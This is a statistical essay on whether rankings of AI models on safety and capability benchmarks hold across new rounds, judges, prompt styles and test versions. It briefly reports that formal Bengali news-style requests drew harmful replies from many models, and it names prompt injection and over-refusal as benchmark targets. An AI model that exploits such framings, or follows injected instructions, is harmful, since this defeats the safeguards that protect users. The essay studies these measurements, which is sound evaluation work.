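*The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice* (Leckie and Goldstein, 2009) considers league tables as forecasts. English parents who chose a secondary school in October 2008 had exam results from 2007, but their children would not sit those exams until 2014. The parents needed a prediction seven years ahead, but the official tables gave margins of error only for past performance.

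In slides on the study, Leckie and Goldstein describe a sample of 274 schools with about 190 pupils each. They estimated each school's effect on exam results, adjusting for pupils' attainment at age 11 and their backgrounds. About 60 per cent of schools differed significantly from the average in 2007, but only about 5 per cent did when Leckie and Goldstein used the same data to predict the 2014 results.

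Most of that drop came from change in the schools themselves. The correlation between school effects in 2002 and 2007 was 0.69, even after the statistical model had separated out chance variation among pupils. Leckie and Goldstein used this five-year figure for their seven-year forecast, which they acknowledged was too optimistic. It enters the prediction as one more multiplier:

predicted effect = 0.69 × reliability × measured effect

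Testing more pupils makes the scores more reliable but does not change the correlation of 0.69 between schools' underlying performance in 2007 and 2014. Even if every school's 2007 performance were measured perfectly, the typical error in predicting its 2014 performance would be 72 per cent of the standard deviation between schools.

An AI model with frozen parameters has no such multiplier, so larger tests can make its place in the ranking almost certain. Companies, with their successive models, are more like schools, so a forecaster who has only the published margin of error for last year's score will be too confident about this year's.

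### Confidence intervals for ranks

Ranks can be very uncertain even when some score differences are real. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, ranked 52 British fertility clinics by live birth rate. They found substantial and significant differences between clinics but great uncertainty about each clinic's rank. They called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance" and warned that small institutions could get undeserved credit or blame.

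The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty of a rank. The analyst randomly draws prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then re-ranks the models using their existing replies to those prompts. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of a model's ranks form its interval. This interval is wide where many models have similar scores.

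Arena has also used a rule that starts from the intervals for scores, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own:

rank = 1 + number of models with a lower limit above this model's upper limit

Several models can share first place under this rule. The rule is cautious because two 95 per cent intervals can overlap even when the gap between the models is significant. If both models have the same standard error and their errors are independent, a gap of 2.8 times that standard error is significant, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 times. A forecaster comparing two particular models should calculate the standard error of the gap directly.

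These intervals reflect measurement error only in the round already run. The next round has its own error, so the score from a repeat of the same size will fall within the first round's 95 per cent interval only about 83 per cent of the time. Intervals for ranks are too narrow as forecasts for the same reason.

### When nearly every model passes

When a test is saturated, most models score near the maximum and the gaps between them are small. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed six safety tests, including Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts written by people. Of the 77 models with results on it, 67 gave safe replies to more than 95 per cent of the prompts. Only 50 scores are possible above that level, so some of the 67 models must tie, and neighbouring models can be no more than 0.08 percentage points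 apart on average. For two models that each fail 2 per cent of the time, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points, ignoring that both answered the same prompts. The order of two such models 0.08 points apart is therefore close to random.

Spagliardi and colleagues tried to get a finer ranking from the same replies with item response theory. This method estimates a latent ability for each model together with the properties of each prompt. In the version they used, the probability of a safe reply is

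P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. A raw score counts every failure equally. Here, a failure on a prompt with high discrimination lowers a model's estimated ability more than a failure on one that separates models poorly.

The formula also explains why saturated tests rank models badly. A prompt provides a²P(1 − P) of information, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of failing. When the chance of a safe reply is 99 per cent, about 25 prompts provide as much information as one prompt at even odds.

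The estimated abilities of the 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which look almost equally safe, could be nearly five units apart. Much of that distance comes from the scale. The first model failed on 43 prompts and the second on one. On a log-odds scale (the logarithm of safe replies divided by failures), that puts them 3.8 units apart before any weighting of prompts.

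It is unclear whether the finer ranking would repeat in new data. The standard error of an ability estimate grows as information decreases, so it is largest for the safest models. If all 1,000 prompts had a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be about 0.15 for the model with 43 failures and 0.71 for the model with one. A one-unit gap would almost certainly repeat between two models like the first, but only about three times in four between two like the second. These estimates are optimistic because they treat the properties of the prompts as known, but those properties are also estimated.

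Spagliardi and colleagues checked that their statistical model reproduced how often each prompt received a safe reply, but they used the same data they had fitted it to, and they say that this doesn't test it on new data. They also held out ten AI models at a time and ranked them using a small number of prompts chosen for each model. On Anthropic Red Team, 51 chosen prompts gave an average rho of 0.91 with the ranking on all 1,000, compared with 0.78 for 51 random prompts. This is good evidence that a few prompts provide most of the information, but weaker evidence that the finer ranking would repeat, because the full score includes the replies to those same 51 prompts. The comparison is also with raw scores, so it can't confirm distinctions that raw scores barely show.

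A more direct test would split the prompts into two random halves, estimate the abilities separately from each half, and correlate the two sets of estimates for only the 67 top models. Until someone publishes such a result, a forecaster can use the ability estimates to distinguish models that are far apart, but should treat models near the top with similar estimates as tied.

### Why 50 items can be enough and 57,477 votes too few

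Small samples can still give a stable ranking if the gaps between scores are wide. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models as content moderators, which decide whether to flag text as harmful. The study drew about 200 items from each of seven tests and ranked five models by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless items. Hu then repeated the ranking 200 times, using 50 random items from each test each time. In 92 per cent of these draws the order of all five models matched the full result, and the average rho was 0.992. With five models, swapping two adjacent models lowers rho by 0.1, so these figures imply that nearly every draw with a different order had just one such swap.

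The models' scores were 0.82, 0.79, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.44, so only the top two were close. The smaller samples came from the same items as the full result, so agreement was more likely than in a real repeat. The top two models were correct on 82.7 and 79.5 per cent of items. Ignoring the benefit of shared items, the formula gives them a 0.78 chance of ranking in the same order in two independent rounds of 50 items per test, and 0.94 with the full 200.

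In the same study, Hu also ranked the five models by calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from how often it is right. These scores were closer together, with two models at 0.195 and 0.197. When Hu cut each test to 50 items, the average rho for this ranking was 0.87.

Huang and colleagues found that removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in each removed vote one of them had lost to a model ranked far below it, 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Unexpected results like these have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry rating. To find the two votes, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between a pair of models, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated all the ratings to confirm the change.

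This is a worst case, since nobody expects a new round to be missing exactly those votes. Huang and colleagues also ran a test that is more useful for forecasting. They removed 1 per cent of the votes at random, 100 times, and the same model stayed first in 77 of the trials. Removing 1 per cent of the data at random shifts a gap by only about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that disappears in 23 per cent of trials must be only around 0.07 standard errors. The reversal formula then gives only about a 52 per cent chance that a second, independent set of 57,477 votes would put the same model first.

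The small number of removed votes is less alarming than it sounds. In a simple contest between two models with 57,477 votes, a lead that barely reaches statistical significance is about 470 votes, so anyone who could choose which votes to discard could erase it by removing 0.8 per cent of all the votes. Huang and colleagues found similar sensitivity in professional basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, although removing 1 per cent at random never did.

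The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 conversation questions judged by experts, was much more robust. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain this. Dataset size also matters. When there are fewer votes, a larger share of them must be removed to overturn a lead of a given number of standard errors, so the percentages make small datasets look more robust than large ones.

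## Changes to the judge, the prompts and the test items

Most publishers change something between rounds. They may reword the judge's instructions, replace prompts that nearly every model now passes, or give the models different tools. The ranking reversals that follow don't come from chance, so testing on more prompts does not prevent them. To see how much each change affects the rankings, researchers keep the models the same and alter one part of the evaluation at a time.

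### Rewording the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one reply from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply under 12 different prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that would help someone carry out the harmful behaviour. Six prompts told the judge to check a reply claim by claim, and the other six told it to assess the reply as a whole. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

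| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Places held (1 = safest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 1–2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 2–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 6 |

The scores changed a lot, and wording alone caused most of the change. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points even among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of persona. The strictest persona prompts called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while milder ones called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

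The order of the models changed much less. Tau between the rankings from two different prompts averaged 0.89, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.80 to 0.96, so switching prompts reversed, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt, although its harmful rate nearly tripled from the mildest prompt to the strictest.

Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable, but the published figures support this only for DeepSeek V3. When Zhang randomly resampled the 400 requests, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 changed order between at least two prompts in 51.5 per cent of the samples. For GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6, in the middle of the ranking, the figure was 83.6 per cent. A single rewording is less likely to reverse two models, because these percentages count a disagreement between any two of the 12 prompts, which form 66 pairs. On the original requests, Sonnet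 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under nine prompts and less safe under two, and they tied under one. Two prompts picked at random would therefore put them in opposite orders about 27 per cent of the time.

Most of the disagreement was about copyright. People can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. On the 100 requests for copyrighted text, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category and none for harassment. These requests are a quarter of the test, so that difference moves the overall score by about 10 points. If a publisher announces a revised judge, a forecaster can re-rank the last round without the copyright items and see which pairs change order.

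The study probably understates how much a real new round would change, because all 12 prompts judged the same stored replies. A new round would usually collect new replies, which would add random variation. Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the ranked models, and it was in both pairs that clearly swapped places on the original requests. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so the results can't show which prompt was right.

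### A different judge model

Zhang also divided the 12 prompts among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74. That figure reflects changes in both the judge model and the prompts, because each model used different prompts. GLM-5 found the most harm, in 14.2 per cent of replies on average, but it used only the prompts with the strictest wording. Sonnet 4.6 had found harm in about 17 per cent of replies with those prompts, so GLM-5's high rate is probably due to its prompts rather than to the model being stricter.

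Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*. They sent 879 harmful requests in English and Bengali to 18 models, then had both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge all 15,822 replies. The overall attack success rate was 53.6 per cent according to Claude and 50.0 per cent according to Gemini, and the two rankings of the models had a rho of 0.98.

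This rho is not directly comparable with the tau of 0.89 between reworded prompts. With 18 models and no ties, up to nine of the 153 pairs of models could have reversed order at a rho of 0.981, which would give a tau of 0.88. Either kind of change to the judge may therefore leave about 19 in 20 pairs in the same order. The Bengali ranking was also easier to preserve, because its models' attack success rates ranged from 3.9 to 89.5 per cent, with many wide gaps between them.

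Switching to a judge with a different threshold for harm is a bigger change. Islam and colleagues also tried Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, which flagged only 15.4 per cent of the replies. Its verdicts on individual replies agreed with those of Claude Opus 4.7 hardly more often than chance. Much of the difference came from replies that were partly harmful.

### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

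In the Bengali study, a reply counted as partial if it named tactics or channels but gave no exact instructions. Partial replies made up 38.9 per cent of the total and fully harmful ones 14.7 per cent. The attack success rate of 53.6 per cent includes both. If only fully harmful replies count, 16 of the 153 pairs of systems switch order based on the published rates, for a tau of about 0.78. DeepSeek V4 Pro moves from fifth least safe to least safe. Here, changing the definition of failure affected the order more than changing the judge model did.

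The effect is larger for small models, which often reply with irrelevant or nonsensical text. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 models with at most 4 billion parameters. Their standard scoring gives 1 for a safe reply, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an unclear one. They then re-ranked the models using five alternatives that a publisher could defend, scoring unclear replies as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or leaving them out.

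The order changed substantially on AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench but hardly at all on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts. For a subset of 16 models, Shaik and colleagues measured the distance between each model's best and worst rank across these treatments. With GPT-4o as the judge, the distance averaged 7.44 places on HarmBench, where GPT-4o labelled 55 per cent of replies unclear, and 0.75 places on Simple Safety Tests, where it labelled 6 per cent unclear. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the averages were 4.50 places on HarmBench and 1.19 on Simple Safety Tests.

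The arithmetic explains the difference. If an unclear reply is worth v, then

score = share of safe replies + v × share of unclear replies

Raising v helps a model in proportion to its share of unclear replies. Two models with equal shares can never swap places, whatever value the publisher chooses. OPT-125M, a small model from 2022, and the newer Qwen 2.5 1.5B had very different shares on AirBench:

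| Model | Safe | Unclear | Harmful | Score if v = 0 | Score if v = 0.5 | Score if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 8% | 81% | 11% | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 7% | 36% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The order reverses once v exceeds about 0.66. Of the 26 models, OPT-125M ranks second if unclear replies count as safe and last if they count as harmful. It rarely gives either dangerous instructions or a coherent refusal.

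Shaik and colleagues suggest also reporting an adjusted score, which multiplies a model's score by its share of clear replies. Readers can use it to spot models that are hard to judge, but it makes a poor safety ranking. On HarmBench, the chat model Danube2 1.8B gave harmful replies to 51 per cent of requests and OPT-125M to only 1 per cent, yet Danube2 ranks higher on the adjusted score, with 0.21 against 0.11.

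The SALAD-Bench result is the weakest of the three, because that test has no unclear category. Shaik and colleagues created an unclear category from the judge's probability scores, with separate cut-offs for each model, and different cut-offs might change the amount of reordering. Larger models produce far fewer unclear replies on AirBench. A forecaster can apply the formula to any ranking published with the share of replies in each category.

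### The same request in a different style

Islam and colleagues wrote their requests in several styles, including plain English, the formal Bengali of newspaper reports, and the casual Bengali of text messages. When the style changed, the change in a single model's attack success rate could be far from the average. For each change of style, the table gives the average change across the 18 models, the standard deviation of the models' individual changes, and the agreement between the rankings under the two styles, all calculated from the published rates.

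| Change of style | Average change | Standard deviation across models | Rho between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Bengali to formal Bengali | +17 points | 9 points | 0.86 |
| Plain English to formal Bengali | +13 points | 26 points | 0.64 |

Switching between casual and formal Bengali had the larger effect on the average but changed the ranking less. Formal Bengali drew harmful responses more often than casual Bengali from 17 of the 18 models. Models often treated the formal request as a journalism assignment and put the harmful details in a mock news report.

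Switching the prompts from plain English to formal Bengali affected models very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate rose from 14.5 to 87.9 per cent and Gemma 4 26B's from 18.5 to 90.8 per cent, while Qwen3 8B's fell from 87.9 to 77.0 per cent. Sampling error explains little of the change in ranking, since each style had more than 170 prompts and the models' rates were mostly far apart.

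Islam and colleagues call this comparison the effect of language, but it also changes the style from a direct question to a newspaper investigation, so it can't show how much of the reordering would come from translation alone. It does show that a safety ranking based on direct questions in English can poorly predict how the same models rank when both the language and style of the prompts change.

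### Newly generated items

A ranking can stay stable when the test items are new. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) built a system that uses a language model to write new test items from outside sources such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents. The system checks that each item suits the test, then favours items that some models pass and others fail. They ran the whole process three times and compared the resulting rankings with one another and with those from aiXamine, an existing collection of fixed tests.

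| Quality tested | Tau between newly generated sets | Tau between fixed tests and new items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Over-refusal | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Hallucination | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, and hallucination means stating false information as fact. For safety, three sets of different prompts from the same process ranked the models in nearly the same order, but that order was unrelated to the one from the fixed tests. The low agreement between new sets on hallucination is to be expected, because most of the models scored within a few points of one another.

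Deniz and colleagues point out that such a disagreement could come from a faulty fixed test or from weaknesses in the models that only new prompts expose. To tell which, they break the fixed score into its parts. They attribute the disagreement to the test if it comes from a few parts that measure something else, and to the models if every part gives a different ranking from the new one.

The fixed safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two run its replies through filters for harmful content. The average of the seven refusal tests had a tau of 0.67 with the new ranking (95 per cent interval 0.48 to 0.84), while the average of the two filter tests had a tau of −0.12. Deniz and colleagues conclude that averaging the two kinds of test hid a fairly stable ranking on refusals.

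The rule treats the new items as the standard, so a flaw in the system that wrote them could make every part of the old test disagree with them. The rule would then attribute the disagreement to the models. To guard against this, two people each labelled 200 of the safety prompts by hand. Their labels matched the system's in 93.5 per cent of cases.

A single family of models also accounts for much of the collapse in agreement. The five Qwen 3.5 models hold the bottom five places on the fixed safety tests but rank from third to joint sixth on the new ones. They refuse almost all of the new harmful requests but score badly on one of the filters. Across the published scores for all 24 models, tau is about −0.10. Without the Qwen 3.5 models it is 0.26. (The study's own figure of −0.02 seems to cover only 20 models, since it counts 190 pairs.)

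A further check with HELM Safety fits this reading. The two studies share ten models, none of them from Qwen. For these ten, the nine-test average agrees with the new ranking at a tau of 0.47, close to the 0.51 for HELM's refusal tests alone. Averaging unlike tests harms the ranking most when some models do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

Under the same judge, the study gives Gemma 3 27B a safe rate of 85.5 per cent in its main results but 13.5 per cent in its comparison of two judges. The claim that the ranking would hold under a different judge depends on that comparison, so it deserves little weight until someone explains the difference.

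### From ImageNet to training before testing

Results from image recognition had suggested that new test items would change rankings little. In the 2019 ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, models scored lower on new images, but their order largely held and the gaps between them widened. The researchers suggested that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, and doubted that models had been tuned too closely to the old ones.

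Gaps also widened within the Gemma 3 family in SSP-Bench. On the fixed safety tests, the smallest of the four models scored 93.3 per cent and the largest 92.2 per cent. On the new items, they scored 93.8 and 85.5 per cent, and only the two largest models swapped places in the ranking.

Language models differ more in their training data than the ImageNet classifiers did. Most of those classifiers were trained on the same million or so labelled photographs, whereas each language model is trained on its developer's own mixture of data. One model may have been trained on thousands of exercises in the format of a particular test, and another on almost none. This is different from contamination, where the training data includes the test items themselves, but it can also determine which model ranks higher.

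In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt tried to remove this difference in preparation by giving every model the same extra training on a benchmark's task before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more closely after this training than they did for the models as released. This suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks.

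The method is harder to use for safety evaluations. Extra training can weaken a model's refusals, so a ranking made afterwards would not describe the models as released, which are the ones the public uses. The method also requires a way to train each model, which outsiders often lack for commercial systems. Forecasters can still use the finding as a warning that a new task format may favour models already trained on it.

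### New harnesses and new versions

A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it can change a score as much as a new model would. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the model's results on a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory.

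The 37-point difference does not affect Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5, which the foundation had scored at 30.16 per cent in July. But ranking models by scores from different harnesses would be a mistake. If an Anthropic harness raised Claude Opus 5's score by the same 37 points, it would reach 67 per cent, above Astra's standard score. The foundation uses the standard score for comparisons with other models.

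Correcting a test can also change the scale of its scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of its hardest set of mathematics problems, with 43 problems instead of the original 50. The wider revision dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If a test's answer key were wrong for 42 per cent of its problems, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, a model that really solves 60 per cent would score about 35 per cent, and one that solves 50 per cent would score 29. The better model would still lead on average, but by 6 points instead of 10, so chance would be more likely to reverse the order.

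Errors in the answer key can also affect some models more than others, for example if most of the errors are in one branch of mathematics. To find out whether this happened, a publisher would need to mark the same models' answers with both the original and the corrected key. The best score on the original version was about 5 per cent in July 2025, but comparing it with later scores on the corrected version can't separate the effect of the correction from the models' progress.

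The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests into one number, poses the same problem whenever its publisher changes the mix of tests. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53. This tie does not show whether one of them led on the old version, or whether the other models kept their order. As with the revised indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a forecaster needs scores for the same models on both versions, not just totals.

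### The condition for keeping the order

All these cases follow from one piece of arithmetic. If model A leads model B by some gap, and a change to the evaluation shifts each model's score, then

new gap = old gap + (shift in A's score − shift in B's score)

The average shift drops out. The pair reverses only if the change favours B over A by more than the old gap.

The ranking can hold even if some models' scores shift more than others. Under the stricter wordings in Zhang's study, harmful rates usually rose most for the models whose rates were already high, which widened the gaps. The ranking can change when a revision affects particular models for reasons unrelated to their old scores, as formal Bengali did with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

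Forecasters can turn this into a probability if they know how much the shifts vary between models. Treating the shifts as normally distributed and unrelated to the old scores,

P(same order) = Φ(old gap / (√2 × standard deviation of the shifts))

The two changes of style in the Bengali study give very different answers:

| Change of style | 10-point gap | 30-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Bengali to formal Bengali | 0.79 | 0.99 |
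| Plain English to formal Bengali | 0.61 | 0.79 |

These estimates are rough because two models with very large shifts account for much of the variation in the second row. The standard deviations already include some sampling error, so adding it again in full would count part of it twice. When publishers announce a change, they could supply the missing number by running several of the previous round's models on both versions and reporting both scores for each model.

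## Safety tests that measure different things

When a safety test has no earlier round, a forecaster may have to use the same models' ranking on another safety test. This works well if both tests measure the same behaviour. Two common tests of whether models refuse harmful requests order roughly 85 per cent of model pairs the same way. Other safety tests predict each other's rankings no better than chance, and some rank models in nearly opposite orders.

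### Twelve models on four agent tests

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four measures of agent safety. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when asked. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in emails, web pages or other material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

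Each model was tested on 50 items from AgentHarm, 50 from InjecAgent, up to 250 from AgentDojo and about 80 from ODCV-Bench. The scores are failure rates in per cent, so lower is safer.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
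| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on ODCV-Bench, yet every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded.

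To measure agreement among all four rankings at once, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For m rankings of n models without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If all the tests rank the models in the same order, some models have very low totals and others very high ones, so S is large. If the tests rank them differently, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals are similar, so S is small.

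W was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. W can't be negative, so this looks like slight agreement, but it is less than chance would usually produce. The average Spearman's rho over all pairs of rankings follows directly from W:

average rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Unrelated rankings have an average rho of 0, which corresponds to a W of 1/m, or 0.25 for four rankings. A W of 0.10 gives an average rho of (0.4 − 1)/3, or −0.2. The p-value of 0.94 means random rankings would agree at least this much 94 per cent of the time.

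### How much the low agreement proves

Li and colleagues conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated. One of the four, InjecAgent, hardly ranks the models, because 10 of the 11 tie at zero and Grok is last only because of a single successful attack. Calculating W from the rounded scores in the table gives 0.15, or 0.19 with an adjustment for ties. Both are still below 0.25, and the difference from the published 0.10 may come from how the study handled ties.

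The other three tests do rank the models, and their pairwise correlations are far from uniform:

| Pair of tests | Rho, 11 models | Rho without Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| AgentHarm and AgentDojo | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | −0.63 | −0.50 |

Without Grok, only the last pair shows much of a relationship, and it is negative. Li and colleagues also found the strongest association in this pair, with a tau-b of −0.53 and a p-value of 0.016. That p-value is above the stricter threshold needed when testing six pairs at once, which is about 0.008 for the strongest pair. If the negative relationship is real, a forecaster could reverse the AgentDojo order to predict the ODCV-Bench order. W can't detect this kind of predictability because it counts opposite orders as disagreement.

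The results are good evidence that these tests don't share one strong safety ranking. If the true correlations averaged 0.5, an average as low as the one observed would hardly ever occur. The results are much weaker evidence about any particular pair of tests. With 11 models, a measured rho of 0 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.6, so the two tests could still have a useful correlation, either positive or negative.

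Measurement error also makes safety tests appear to agree less than they do. The top five models on AgentHarm are separated by one item in 50. Among the ten models other than Grok, sampling error accounts for more than half of the variance in AgentHarm scores, so their reliability is about 0.4. Even with a perfectly measured test of the same property, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.65. GPT-5.4, which tied for first on AgentHarm, was also the judge.

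Model rankings were much more stable within AgentDojo, which has five simulated workplaces. Tau-b between the rankings in four of them ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. (Only five models completed the fifth.) So a model's rank in the banking tasks was a good guide to its rank in the travel tasks, but not to its rank on another test.

Li and colleagues take this consistency as confirmation that the three scores of 100 per cent reflect real vulnerability, but a scoring error that affected every workplace would produce equally consistent scores. The same three models resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent, which covers the same risk. Either the attacks differ greatly in strength or one of the tests is faulty, and reading a sample of the transcripts would help show which.

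### Three qualities behind eight tests

Much larger datasets can show which tests have correlated scores. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected replies from 192 chat models to eight safety tests. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each test, then looked for factors, hidden qualities that make scores on several tests rise and fall together. The factor analysis used the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

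One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the models' abilities and fitted the data poorly. Two factors explained 69 per cent, while three explained 77 per cent and fitted the data well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB measure refusal strictness by testing whether models refuse harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard also measures it, but scores it in the opposite direction, giving models harmless requests that look harmful and scoring them higher for answering. Models that do best on HarmBench therefore tend to do worst on OR-Bench-Hard.

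The correlations can be turned into forecasts with the formula used earlier for reliability, if abilities are roughly normally distributed.

| Ranking used | Ranking predicted | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 85% |
| AdvBench | Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 70% |
| Refusal strictness | Contextual harm | 0.65 | 73% |
| Refusal strictness | Truthfulness | 0.01 | 50% |
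| HarmBench or SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | −0.67 to −0.77 | 22–27% |

The third and fourth rows compare the underlying factors, so rankings from actual tests would usually agree less closely. The negative correlation in the last row is as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same size, provided the forecaster knows to reverse the order. A forecaster who used the HarmBench ranking unchanged to predict OR-Bench-Hard would get about three in four pairs of systems wrong.

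A test's stated purpose doesn't always indicate which factor it belongs to. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, but it shares a factor with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. AdvBench also tests refusal of harmful requests, but it belongs to the contextual harm factor, along with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

The tests' scoring methods may explain some of this. All four tests in the refusal group use language models as judges. AdvBench and Health-ORSC search replies for set phrases. Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier, and TruthfulQA uses a trained model that compares replies with reference answers. The factors therefore match the scoring methods as well as the subject matter. Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring all the replies with the same judge and repeating the analysis.

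The number of factors is also less certain than the 77 per cent suggests. A standard check compares the factors with those found in random data. One version of this check supported three factors, and another supported two. Two of the three factors are based on only two tests each. The strong agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and their opposition to OR-Bench-Hard, do not depend on the number of factors.

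A forecaster may not need to run complete tests on a new model that has no scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 75 selected items, 25 per factor, were enough to recover all three abilities. That is under 2 per cent of the items in the eight tests. The resulting estimates would predict scores on other tests of the same qualities, but not on a test like AgentDojo, because none of the eight has the models act as agents.

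### How capability enters a safety score

Rankings on two safety tests can also agree because both depend on general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues warned that many safety benchmarks track capability, so improvements in capability can be mistaken for improvements in safety. If that were true of every safety test, a forecaster could predict safety rankings from capability scores.

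More recent evidence on agents shows that the relationship depends on how a test is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They also measured the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

One of the safety tests, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of an agent's actions and asks whether each is safe. Different scores computed from the same answers had very different correlations with general knowledge:

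| Score on R-Judge | What it rewards | Rho with MMLU | Rho with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Finding unsafe records with few false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | Correct answers on both safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | Recognising safe records as safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The first two scores depend on noticing what went wrong in a record, which is harder for a model that knows less. Specificity does not measure this, and a model can get perfect specificity by calling every record safe.

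F1, the test's official score, has the reverse flaw. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

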